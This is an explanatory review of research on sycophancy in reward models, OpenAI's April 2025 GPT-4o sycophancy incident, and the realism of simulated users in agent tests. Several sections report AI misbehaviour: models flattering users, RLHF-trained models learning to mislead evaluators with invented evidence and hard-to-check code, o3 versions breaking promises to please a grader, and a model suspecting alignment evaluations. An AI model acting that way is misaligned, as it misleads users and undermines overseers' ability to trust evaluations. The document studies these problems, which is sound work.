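Shapira and colleagues measured the tilt in three public reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They took prompts from Sharma and colleagues' published test set. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer, as in the muscle example, and in others the user asked the model whether it was sure of its first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first.

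The supportive answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was slightly higher when users challenged the model's first answer, and it was similar for all three reward models. On the remaining prompts, corrections had the higher average reward, so optimising for the same reward model could increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others. This may help explain the mixed results for Claude 2.

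The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-$N$ selection to answers from a different language model. As $N$ grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often where the tilt was positive and less often where it was negative, as the theory predicts. Because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers, the experiment mainly tests whether a tilt measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. A public model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

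The estimate of 30–40% has some weaknesses. The two instructions probably also changed the tone and length of the answers, which the researchers didn't control for, so part of the tilt could be a preference for an encouraging style. Not every prompt contains a false belief. In one template the user suggests the correct answer, and one prompt asks for the model's favourite colour. The experiment also starts with finished reward models, and Shapira and colleagues didn't compute $B$ for the labels used to train them, so only the mathematics supports the step from labels to tilt.

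### Correcting the reward

A developer could cancel the tilt by subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{M_1}{M_0}\right)$$

In the muscle example, $\lambda$ is 0.405 at any pressure, which removes the gap and keeps agreement at 30%. Among models that agree no more often than the base model, this penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. It doesn't remove sycophancy already in the base model. Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers also propose a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This would keep average agreement steady, though agreement could still rise on some prompts.

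The penalty requires an automatic detector of agreement and a way to identify prompts that contain a false belief. A detector would easily catch an answer that begins by telling the user they are right, but it might miss one that describes how an inactive body goes soft and never mentions that muscle can't become fat. Training would then reward the model for endorsing beliefs in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this danger and haven't tested their penalty in training. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection.

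Another approach is to change who labels the answers. Annotators may favour an answer that endorses a user's mistake because it seems kinder, or because they share the mistake. Shared mistakes should be a more common reason among people who judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic reward models than independent labelling does, but they report no test of it. PRISM's participants judged answers to their own prompts and HelpSteer3's annotators didn't, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways for a comparison to test the conjecture. A fair test would have the prompt's author and independent annotators judge the same answers. Independent labelling wouldn't remove the bias entirely, since crowdworkers in the misconception experiment sometimes preferred the endorsing answer even though they weren't the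 users who held the false beliefs.

### Sycophancy from earlier training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most sycophancy arises before a model learns from preferences. They tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Three benchmarks measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it agreed with the user's opinions, and how far it protected the user's self-image when giving advice. After training on worked examples, each model's score on each benchmark was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it in another four. The largest increase after that stage, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, came from training with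 checkable rewards.

These results are compatible with the covariance formula, which predicts how behaviour changes from the base model, not how sycophantic that model was. But they mean that an auditor who finds a sycophantic chatbot can't assume that annotators caused the sycophancy.

These results are weaker evidence about the effect of human labels, because GPT-4o rated the answers in Tülu's preference data. Many of the worked examples were also written by other language models that had been through preference training themselves, so human preferences could have entered through the examples, a route Yang and colleagues say they cannot trace. The models are also small, with three to eight billion parameters. In all three families, the chosen answers in the preference data activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did, so the labels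 did favour it to some extent.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of models from five open families. Raw pretrained models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. Yang and colleagues, however, found that raw models abandoned between 59% and 78% of their correct answers. The tests differ, and raw models are poor at holding a conversation, so the test format may greatly affect the results. Neither result identifies preference training as the origin of this behavior, since some of the further-trained versions that Yao and colleagues tested had learned only from worked examples after pretraining.

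Some apparent sycophancy may not be directed at the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models also revise their answers towards claims from other sources. When the user and an outside source gave different wrong answers, models adopted the outside source's answer more often. An auditor can check for this by attributing the same false claim to the user in one prompt and to a reference book in another. If the model accepts the claim equally often, the cause is more likely a general tendency to accept claims in the prompt than deference to the user.

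### Values that the labels didn't supply

A reward model usually begins as a language model, so it too can have tendencies from earlier training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They took questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used reward models to score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as the answer. A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama to "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same labels.

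The pattern held across ten leading public reward models. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked words about relationships higher. The team then trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical labels and settings. The gap narrowed early in training, then levelled off. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 labelled pairs, which still didn't close the gap between these models and ones built on Qwen, a third family.

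An auditor who finds a bias in a reward model can train a second one on the same labels but from a different starting model. If the bias disappears, the labels alone didn't cause it. However, Christian and colleagues tested reward models on one-word answers, which is artificial, and they didn't train chatbots against these models to see whether the chatbots picked up the same values.

Averages can hide biases in an audit of reward models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) examined 27 models, five of them in depth, and compared scores for stereotyped and anti-stereotyped continuations of short texts. The leading reward models favoured the anti-stereotyped continuation for race and religion but the stereotyped one for gender and occupation. These opposing tendencies cancelled out, so an overall score near zero looked like neutrality. Models that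 ranked higher on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (a correlation of 0.56), but this wasn't true of gender stereotypes (−0.37).

The wording of a test can affect the result more than the choice of reward model. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also checked whether reward models scored a morally acceptable action above an unacceptable one. With a generic question as the prompt, one of the largest models was right 39% of the time. When the prompt specified what kind of answer to give, the same model was right 99.6% of the time. An auditor who had tried only the first prompt could have concluded that the model tends to score unacceptable actions higher.

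Public audits also seem to leave out the reward models that matter most, those behind the leading commercial chatbots. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), a study of whose opinions reward models favour, covers only open models that the researchers could run themselves, mostly with data from the third quarter of 2024.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a reward making a commercial chatbot more sycophantic involved feedback from end users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

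In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers illustrate how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.5 points above an endorsement, while the thumbs signal scores the endorsement 1 point higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the combined score favors the correction by 0.2 points, and training discourages sycophancy. At 40%, the combined score favors the endorsement by 0.1 points, and training encourages sycophancy, even though neither signal has changed.

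OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the users over the testers. The A/B test was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users enjoy being flattered, a flattering model will do well on both the reward and the test.

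By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and published no data with it. It didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed. The company also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. People who press a thumbs button are judging answers to their own prompts, so the incident fits the conjecture about prompt authors but doesn't test it.

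### When labels pass a test before training and fail afterwards

A developer can check annotators' accuracy before training by having them judge answers whose correctness is known. Training then changes the model's answers, and the annotators may judge the new ones less accurately.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with two small models. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers trained the question-answering model against reward models that had learned from people's judgements. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because their evaluators usually checked programs with a few simple tests. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer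 about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Nobody told them whether an answer came from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in evaluators' approval | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on LMArena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Passages, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
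| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, the models' answers were barely more often correct, but evaluators approved more of them. On the passage task, evaluators judged answers less accurately than chance after the model was trained against the task-specific reward model. Among answers that were wrong both before and after this training, the share they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong.

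The models are old and the time limits were strict, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. But a developer can't assume that an error rate measured on answers from before training still holds afterwards. It should have annotators judge answers of known correctness again at several points during training and count how many wrong answers they accept, because a rise in approval could otherwise look like an improvement.

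Even with accurate labels, a model may learn to work out what its grader (the process that scores its answers) rewards instead of learning what the labels were meant to teach. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that learned the intended lesson and one that learned to please the grader behave the same way. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on different sets of made-up documents about its own training. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. If the model cares only about what its developer wants, changing the grader's supposed preference in this way shouldn't pull its behaviour towards the grader.

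The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single reinforcement learning run. In one test, the model had to break a promise to its supervisor to complete a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to favor the grader's supposed preferences more strongly over those of users or developers. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat for reward increased the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

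A model like the late version of o3 might correct a user's mistake about muscle when it expects the grader to reward accuracy, and endorse the mistake when it expects the grader to reward pleasing the user. Checking the labels, or even the reward model, wouldn't reveal this, because the behaviour depends on what the trained model believes about the grader. The run was designed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The tests also covered coding and honesty in simulated work, so they don't show how strongly a chatbot trained mainly on human preferences would follow its grader.

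## Checking whether simulated users behave like people

A developer may train or test a shop's chatbot with simulated customers. An auditor can check whether the simulated customers write like people, whether their conversations turn out the way real customers' do, and whether their answers, taken together, match those of the population they represent. A simulator can pass one of these checks and fail the others. For example, one that makes convincing typos may tolerate mistakes that would drive a real customer away.

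### Real people in a customer-service test

Much of the evidence about outcomes comes from τ-bench, a test of AI agents in customer service with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, a simulated user with written instructions, such as to return part of an order, contacts the agent. The agent can look up and change records in a database and must follow the company's policies. A program then checks whether the database is in the one correct final state and whether the agent gave the user all the required information. Because scoring is automatic, researchers can replace the simulated user with a person, keep everything else the same, and compare the scores.

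In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o completed 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The researchers couldn't rule out that Sonnet 4.5 had seen the tasks in training. Either way, an agent's score is hard to interpret without knowing which model played the customer.

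They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and gave each person four tasks from a set of 18. The set contained three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had completed in all five. The simulated success rate on the set was therefore 50%. With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time overall, but the gap was larger at some difficulty levels. On tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

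To capture such gaps, the researchers used a calibration error:

$$\text{error} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of people's conversations at that level. The error was 15.1 points for the American participants.

Even a perfect simulator would have produced some of this error, because the researchers sorted the tasks by their results in five simulated runs and then compared people with those same runs. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 30%, it will fail all five runs 17% of the time, and the task will look impossible. Comparing people with fresh simulated runs would have avoided this. The artefact is less likely to explain the shortfall at the 60% level. It also doesn't explain the differences between groups of participants, since every group is compared with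 the same runs.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
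| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The agent did 11 points worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Among people over 55 the gap was 19 points, though only 22 speakers of the dialect were in that age group. The overall gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But all the speakers they recruited for this dialect were Black and all those for the standard dialect were White, so the gap may reflect other differences between the groups. Success rates didn't differ significantly between countries, but the simulated user was as poor a stand-in for young Indians as for young speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who tested only with this simulated user would have seen a 50% success rate and no sign that the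 agent did worse with some customers.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. People more often caused the failure themselves by misunderstanding their instructions or only partly following them. The experiment may have caused some of these failures, because the participants were acting out tasks they had been given, and real customers are less likely to misunderstand what they want.

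### How simulated customers differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the full benchmark with 451 people and compared them with 31 models playing the customer, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. They recruited the participants in three separate batches, each covering all 165 tasks, so they could measure how much groups of people differ from one another. That difference gives a realistic ceiling for a simulator.

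Their User-Sim Index runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four cover behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives at once, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react to the agent's errors. The others cover how often the agent succeeds and how the customer rates it afterwards. For each behaviour, such as being polite, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

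where $M$ is the simulator's figure and $H$ is people's. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0, while people scored 92.9 against one another. A model's general ability did not predict its index well, except among OpenAI's models. The index can also overstate how closely a simulator resembles people, because it compares overall figures. A simulator whose customers were all mildly polite could match a population in which some people are effusive and others curt.

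People often wrote short messages, which made up 29% of their turns but 1% of GPT-4o's. Simulators tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers before the agent asked. When the agent made a mistake, people complained or grew irritated, while simulators calmly tried another approach. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

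Participants' judgments of whether a conversation had succeeded often differed from the automatic score. Participants rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, and they rated 33% of those it had marked as successes as failures or only partial successes. Neither measure is fully reliable, because the program accepts only one outcome as correct, and a customer who can't see the database may wrongly believe that a refund went through. An auditor should therefore compare simulated users with people on both measures.

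Counts of politeness or short messages cover only the behaviours somebody thought to list, but a trained detector can pick up others. For *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with a chatbot. They trained a model to distinguish these from simulated conversations, and it was right 99% of the time on conversations it hadn't seen, up from 57% before training. A far simpler program that looked only at single words and pairs of words reached 92%, so wording alone was usually enough to tell the two apart.

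A detector may miss simulated users unlike those it was trained on. When Meshi and colleagues trained one only on a role-playing simulator, it recognised just 4% of the conversations from a trained user simulator. A developer who reports that a detector couldn't tell their simulated users from people should also report which simulators the detector was trained on.

### More favourable results

Simulated conversations can be easy to detect from their wording even when the simulated user reacts sensibly. *ConvApparel* tested reactions with two chatbots, one helpful and one designed to misread requests and digress into trivia. Real shoppers were less satisfied and more frustrated with the bad one. The researchers then built simulators using only conversations with the good chatbot and had them talk to the bad one. One simulator was trained on these conversations, and another looked up three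 similar conversations before each message. Both showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. A simulator given only instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient, according to Meshi and Goldman's (2026) summary of *ConvApparel*.

This is encouraging for developers who want to test a chatbot unlike those in their logs, but it covers only one kind of bad chatbot. The frustration scores also have a weakness. An AI judge assigned them, and they correlated only weakly with the frustration shoppers reported (about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement). Human observers who read the conversations did no better. The simulators therefore reproduced the frustration an outsider can see, which isn't necessarily what the shopper felt.

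*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable result about outcomes. In 909 conversations, 107 crowdworkers solved a maths problem or wrote a document with one of nine AI assistants, then rated the assistant. GPT-4o then played the users, and an AI judge rated the assistants. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings across 27 groups, each combining one assistant with one difficulty level or document type. With plain role-playing, the rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator also received a profile of an individual user, covering habits such as message length and how they ask for clarification. A simulated conversation cost around ten cents, and a real one cost more than five dollars.

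These findings are compatible with the gaps on τ-bench, because a rank correlation measures only whether the simulated users put the assistants in the right order. If they make every assistant look 14 points better than people do, the order doesn't change. A simulator may therefore help a developer choose between two assistants even if it badly misjudges how well either would serve customers.

The correlations might be lower elsewhere, for two reasons. GPT-4o had extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator then had to re-enact, so the study tested whether the simulator could imitate known users rather than predict new ones. People also rated all the assistants similarly for writing documents, except two small, weaker models. Much of the correlation for that task may come from telling those two from the rest, which is easier than ranking good assistants.

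### Why role-playing simulators cooperate too much

Role-playing simulators run on assistant models, which developers have trained to be cooperative and thorough. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this tendency inside a model, the nine-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. They took 720 real conversations on 24 kinds of subject and had the model reflect on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. As it began each reflection, they recorded its activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. They then averaged the differences:

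$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} \left( h(d, \text{user}) - h(d, \text{assistant}) \right)$$

Here $D$ is the set of conversations and $h$ is the list of activations. Both reflections are about the same conversation, so its subject largely cancels out, and the remainder, $v$, represents the difference between the roles.

When the researchers added a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model was writing a request, the request became shorter, plainer and less formal. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. In a request for help with flat-pack furniture, the model wrote two short sentences when $v$ was added and a three-sentence specification, including a check of the parts against the diagram, when it was subtracted. The direction $v$ also pointed modestly away from the directions for traits such as "accommodating" and "cooperative".

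Pushing a simulator in this direction is a crude remedy. In the tutoring task from *SimulatorArena*, real students expressed doubt in 33.7% of their messages and made mistakes in 9.7%. The unmodified simulator was fairly close, at 39.4% and 12.7%, but the strongest push raised these figures to 57.2% and 24.7%. The simulator also asked clarifying questions in about three quarters of its messages, twice as often as students did, and the push barely changed this. A strong push also made simulators with a profile of a particular student resemble that student less, because it moved every simulated student towards the same generic user.

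Jeong and colleagues also found that a simulator's activations moved back towards the assistant's role as a conversation went on. An auditor who reads only the opening messages could therefore miss this shift.

The experiment shows that a model represents the two roles differently and that the difference affects how it writes. It doesn't show that assistant training caused the excess cooperation, because the researchers didn't compare the model with a version from before that training. *Flipping the Dialogue* provides more direct evidence. Naous and colleagues trained user simulators from two versions of the same models, and those built from the raw pretrained version predicted real users' messages better than those built from the assistant version.

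### What training on real conversations changes

The simulator from that study, UserLM-8B, was trained on about 344,000 WildChat conversations. It was much better than GPT-4o at staying in its role. In one test, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, gave an answer in about 61% of cases, compared with 6% for UserLM-8B. UserLM-8B was also far better at recognising when a real user would have ended the conversation. Its messages scored as only slightly less human than real ones on a commercial detector of AI-written text.

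GPT-4o's average score as an assistant on mathematics and coding tasks was 57.4% when UserLM-8B simulated the user and 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o did. Naous and colleagues call the lower figure more realistic, but they didn't test human users on these tasks, so we can't tell which figure is closer to the score with real users. UserLM-8B also left out more of the task information and often added requirements, such as a name for the function, so it may have caused some of the assistant's failures.

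The results on τ-bench support this suspicion. Zhou and colleagues gave UserLM-8B an index of only 61.7, below many role-playing simulators. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent, and it gave nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details per turn as people did. A simulator can also make an agent fail more often without being more realistic. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8B than with people, which the researchers attribute to the simulator's difficulty in following complex instructions.

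Its successor, UserLM-2.0, is meant to combine natural wording with reliable instruction-following. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* counts a simulated conversation as valid if it conveys at least 80% of the task's details, ends properly, avoids basic errors such as copying out the instructions, and is classified as real by at least one of three detectors. By this standard, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best previously released simulator and 80.2% for real conversations. For tasks with seven details to convey, 12.6% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid.

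Requiring a simulator to fool only one of three detectors is lenient. The strictest detector, which was trained specifically against each simulator, gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average probability of 9% of being real, compared with 96% for real conversations. The model's average was 25% before reinforcement learning, so that training made it better at its tasks but easier for a dedicated detector to recognise.

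Rewarding a simulator for sounding natural can also backfire. When the researchers never retrained the detector that gave the reward, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to earn the full reward by writing longer messages over fewer turns. When an AI judge gave the reward instead, between 14% and 25% of conversations passed as natural, compared with 42% when there was no reward for naturalness. A simulator can exploit a flawed reward just as an assistant can, so an auditor should test the simulator with detectors that were not used to train it.

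In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator with rewards from an AI judge. The judge saw a person's earlier messages, the real next message and the simulator's version, and rated from 1 to 7 which of the two the person was more likely to have written. The researchers capped the reward at a rating of 5 because, in early trials, the simulator had learned to write messages that seemed more human to the judge than the real ones.

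People were then asked to choose between a real message and the simulator's, and to pick the real one. When the simulator imitated PRISM's participants in chats, people picked its message 57% of the time. For Reddit comments, the figure was 50%, which is what guessing would give. A perfect imitation would also be chosen half the time, so the 57% suggests that the simulator matched people's idea of how a user writes slightly better than real users did, not that it was more accurate. The test covered only single messages, so a simulator could pass it and still be too patient over a whole conversation.

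### Agreeing with one another and still wrong

A developer without enough human data might run several simulators and trust the results when they agree. Zerhoudi (2026) tested this idea in *Wrong Together*, using opinion surveys where the true answers are known. Six language models answered 60 questions as if they were people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with real people's answers from two large international surveys. Such answers can be used to estimate the share of people in a country who choose an option, or how far that share differs between two countries.

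Suppose 40% of people in country A and 30% in country B say yes to a question, and the six simulators answer as follows.

| | Country A | Country B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Six simulators | 55, 56, 57, 57, 58, 59% | 45, 46, 47, 47, 48, 49% | 10 points each |
| Simulators' average | 57% | 47% | 10 points |
| Error of the average | +17 points | +17 points | 0 |

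The simulators' average is 17 points too high in both countries, even though individual simulators differ from that average by only one point on average. Adding more simulators with the same bias wouldn't reduce this error. The estimated difference between the countries is still exactly right, because subtracting one estimate from the other removes the shared error.

Zerhoudi splits each simulator's error on a given question and option into three parts:

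$$e_{s,c} = a + p_c + m_{s,c}$$

The first part, $a$, is the same for every simulator $s$ and country $c$. The second, $p_c$, is the same for every simulator but varies by country, and the third, $m_{s,c}$, is specific to one simulator in one country. Subtracting country B's error from country A's removes $a$ but leaves the differences in $p$ and $m$. Simulators differ from each other within a country only because of $m$. In the example, $a$ is 17, $p$ is zero and $m$ ranges from −2 to 2.

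Across the surveys, the simulators shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and 65% of that shared part was constant across countries. Comparing two countries cancels the constant part, which is about 38% of the total error variance. Disagreement between simulators was therefore better at identifying bad estimates of differences between countries (AUC 0.87) than bad estimates for single countries (AUC 0.71).

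Real estimates did worse than the invented ones, with an average error of 19.9 points for single countries and still 16.6 points for differences between them. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as valid if it was within 10 points of the human figure, allowing for sampling error. Of 14,388 estimated differences, 20% were valid, 32% were invalid and the data were inconclusive for the rest. Among the conclusive cases, 63.7% were invalid when each question was weighted equally. This fell only to 54.8% after excluding the fifth of estimates on which the simulators disagreed most. Disagreement between simulators is therefore useful for deciding which estimates to check with people first, but the others still need checking.

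Some human data can correct the shared error. Zerhoudi used real answers from seven countries to estimate the part of the error shared across countries for each question, then subtracted it from the estimates for the other five countries. Their average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points. Using other questions' corrections instead raised it to 24.6, so the benefit came from knowing each question's bias.

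The study is about survey answers, but the same reasoning applies when a developer uses simulated users to compare two versions of an assistant. The comparison is still right if the simulated users overstate satisfaction with both versions by 17 points, but they will hide some of the difference if they are more forgiving of the worse version. Zerhoudi warns that somebody has to test whether the bias is the same for both. Evidence from τ-bench suggests it may not be, because simulated customers there were especially forgiving of mistakes, which would favour an agent that makes more of them.

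### Assistants that suspect a test

Even a simulator that passed all these checks would give misleading results if the assistant recognised the conversation as a test and behaved differently. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, and an ordinary shopping conversation may arouse less suspicion. But if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its good behaviour with simulated users is weaker evidence of how it will treat real ones.

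Simulated users could add to the suspicion. If word pairs alone can identify most simulated shoppers, a capable assistant may also notice signs of simulation, though none of these studies checked whether it does. More natural wording would remove one clue but leave others, such as a fictional company or an unusually tidy problem.

To measure how simulated users affect an assistant, an auditor could give it the opening turns of real and simulated conversations about the same tasks, then compare how often its written reasoning mentions a test and how it treats the user. A difference in treatment would matter even if the assistant never mentioned a test, because a model can respond to signs that a user is simulated without writing about them.

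## Measuring what simulated users do to the models trained with them

Comparing simulated users' messages with real ones shows how they differ, but not which differences affect an assistant trained with simulated users. A lack of typos, for example, may affect the assistant less than a habit of giving order numbers unasked. A more direct measure is how well an assistant trained with the simulator works for real people, which Suh and colleagues call the simulator's downstream utility.

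### Changing only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues trained copies of a small assistant, the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with four simulated users. The simplest was a role-playing simulator that made up every message. A second role-playing simulator took its opening message from a real WildChat conversation and made up the rest. A third did the same but also received a random personality for each conversation, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The fourth was a simulator trained on WildChat, which also started from real opening messages. All four used the same 14-billion-parameter model, and the same two AI judges supplied the reward. Each training run took about 100,000 simulated conversations.

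The researchers then recruited 283 people. Each chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult, and worked on it for at least five turns with two unnamed assistants. Both assistants answered every message, the participant picked the better answer, and the conversation continued from there.

Participants preferred the assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator over the starting assistant 50.6 ± 4.2% of the time, which shows no clear preference. They preferred the assistant that learned from the trained simulator over the starting assistant 58.1 ± 3.8% of the time, and over the role-playing simulator's assistant 57.3 ± 3.8% of the time. They often called the answers from the trained simulator's assistant personal and attentive to context, though some found them too long. They tended to find the role-playing simulator's assistant thorough but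 stiff, with too many bullet points.

The two simulators in this study differed in their training, and only the trained one started from real opening messages. Participants never tried the assistants trained with the two better role-playing simulators. The study therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the opening messages, and only the automatic tests provide some evidence on that.

### Results on WildBench

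WildBench is a set of 1,024 tasks from WildChat conversations. The assistant writes the last answer in a real conversation, and AI judges check it against a list of about 11 requirements specific to that task. Suh and colleagues used three judges that were not used in training. The table also includes an assistant trained on recorded conversations without any simulated user. The table's last two columns give average scores out of 100 from the judges used in training.

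| Assistant trained with | WildBench requirements met | Win rate over starting assistant | Score with its own simulator | Score with an unfamiliar simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting assistant) | 51.1% | – | – | 61.1 |
| Role-playing | 53.6% | 55.4 ± 2.7% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-playing, real opening messages | 56.6% | 59.9 ± 2.7% | 86.8 | 74.7 |
| Role-playing, real opening messages and personalities | 57.7% | 61.3 ± 2.7% | 83.8 | 76.8 |
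| Trained simulator | 61.5% | 68.4 ± 2.6% | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| Recorded conversations only | 61.0% | 67.9 ± 2.6% | – | 80.9 |

The assistant that learned from the trained simulator met 7.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one that learned from the simplest role-playing simulator. Adding real opening messages to the role-playing simulator closed 3.0 points of that gap, and adding personalities closed another 1.1. The trained simulator's assistant still scored 3.8 points higher than the best role-playing simulator's, so its advantage doesn't come only from the opening messages.

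The gap between the trained simulator and the simplest role-playing one was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and exceeded 10 points in role-playing and editing tasks. The difference was not significant in mathematics and coding. Those tasks tend to have a correct answer, so less depends on how the assistant handles the user.

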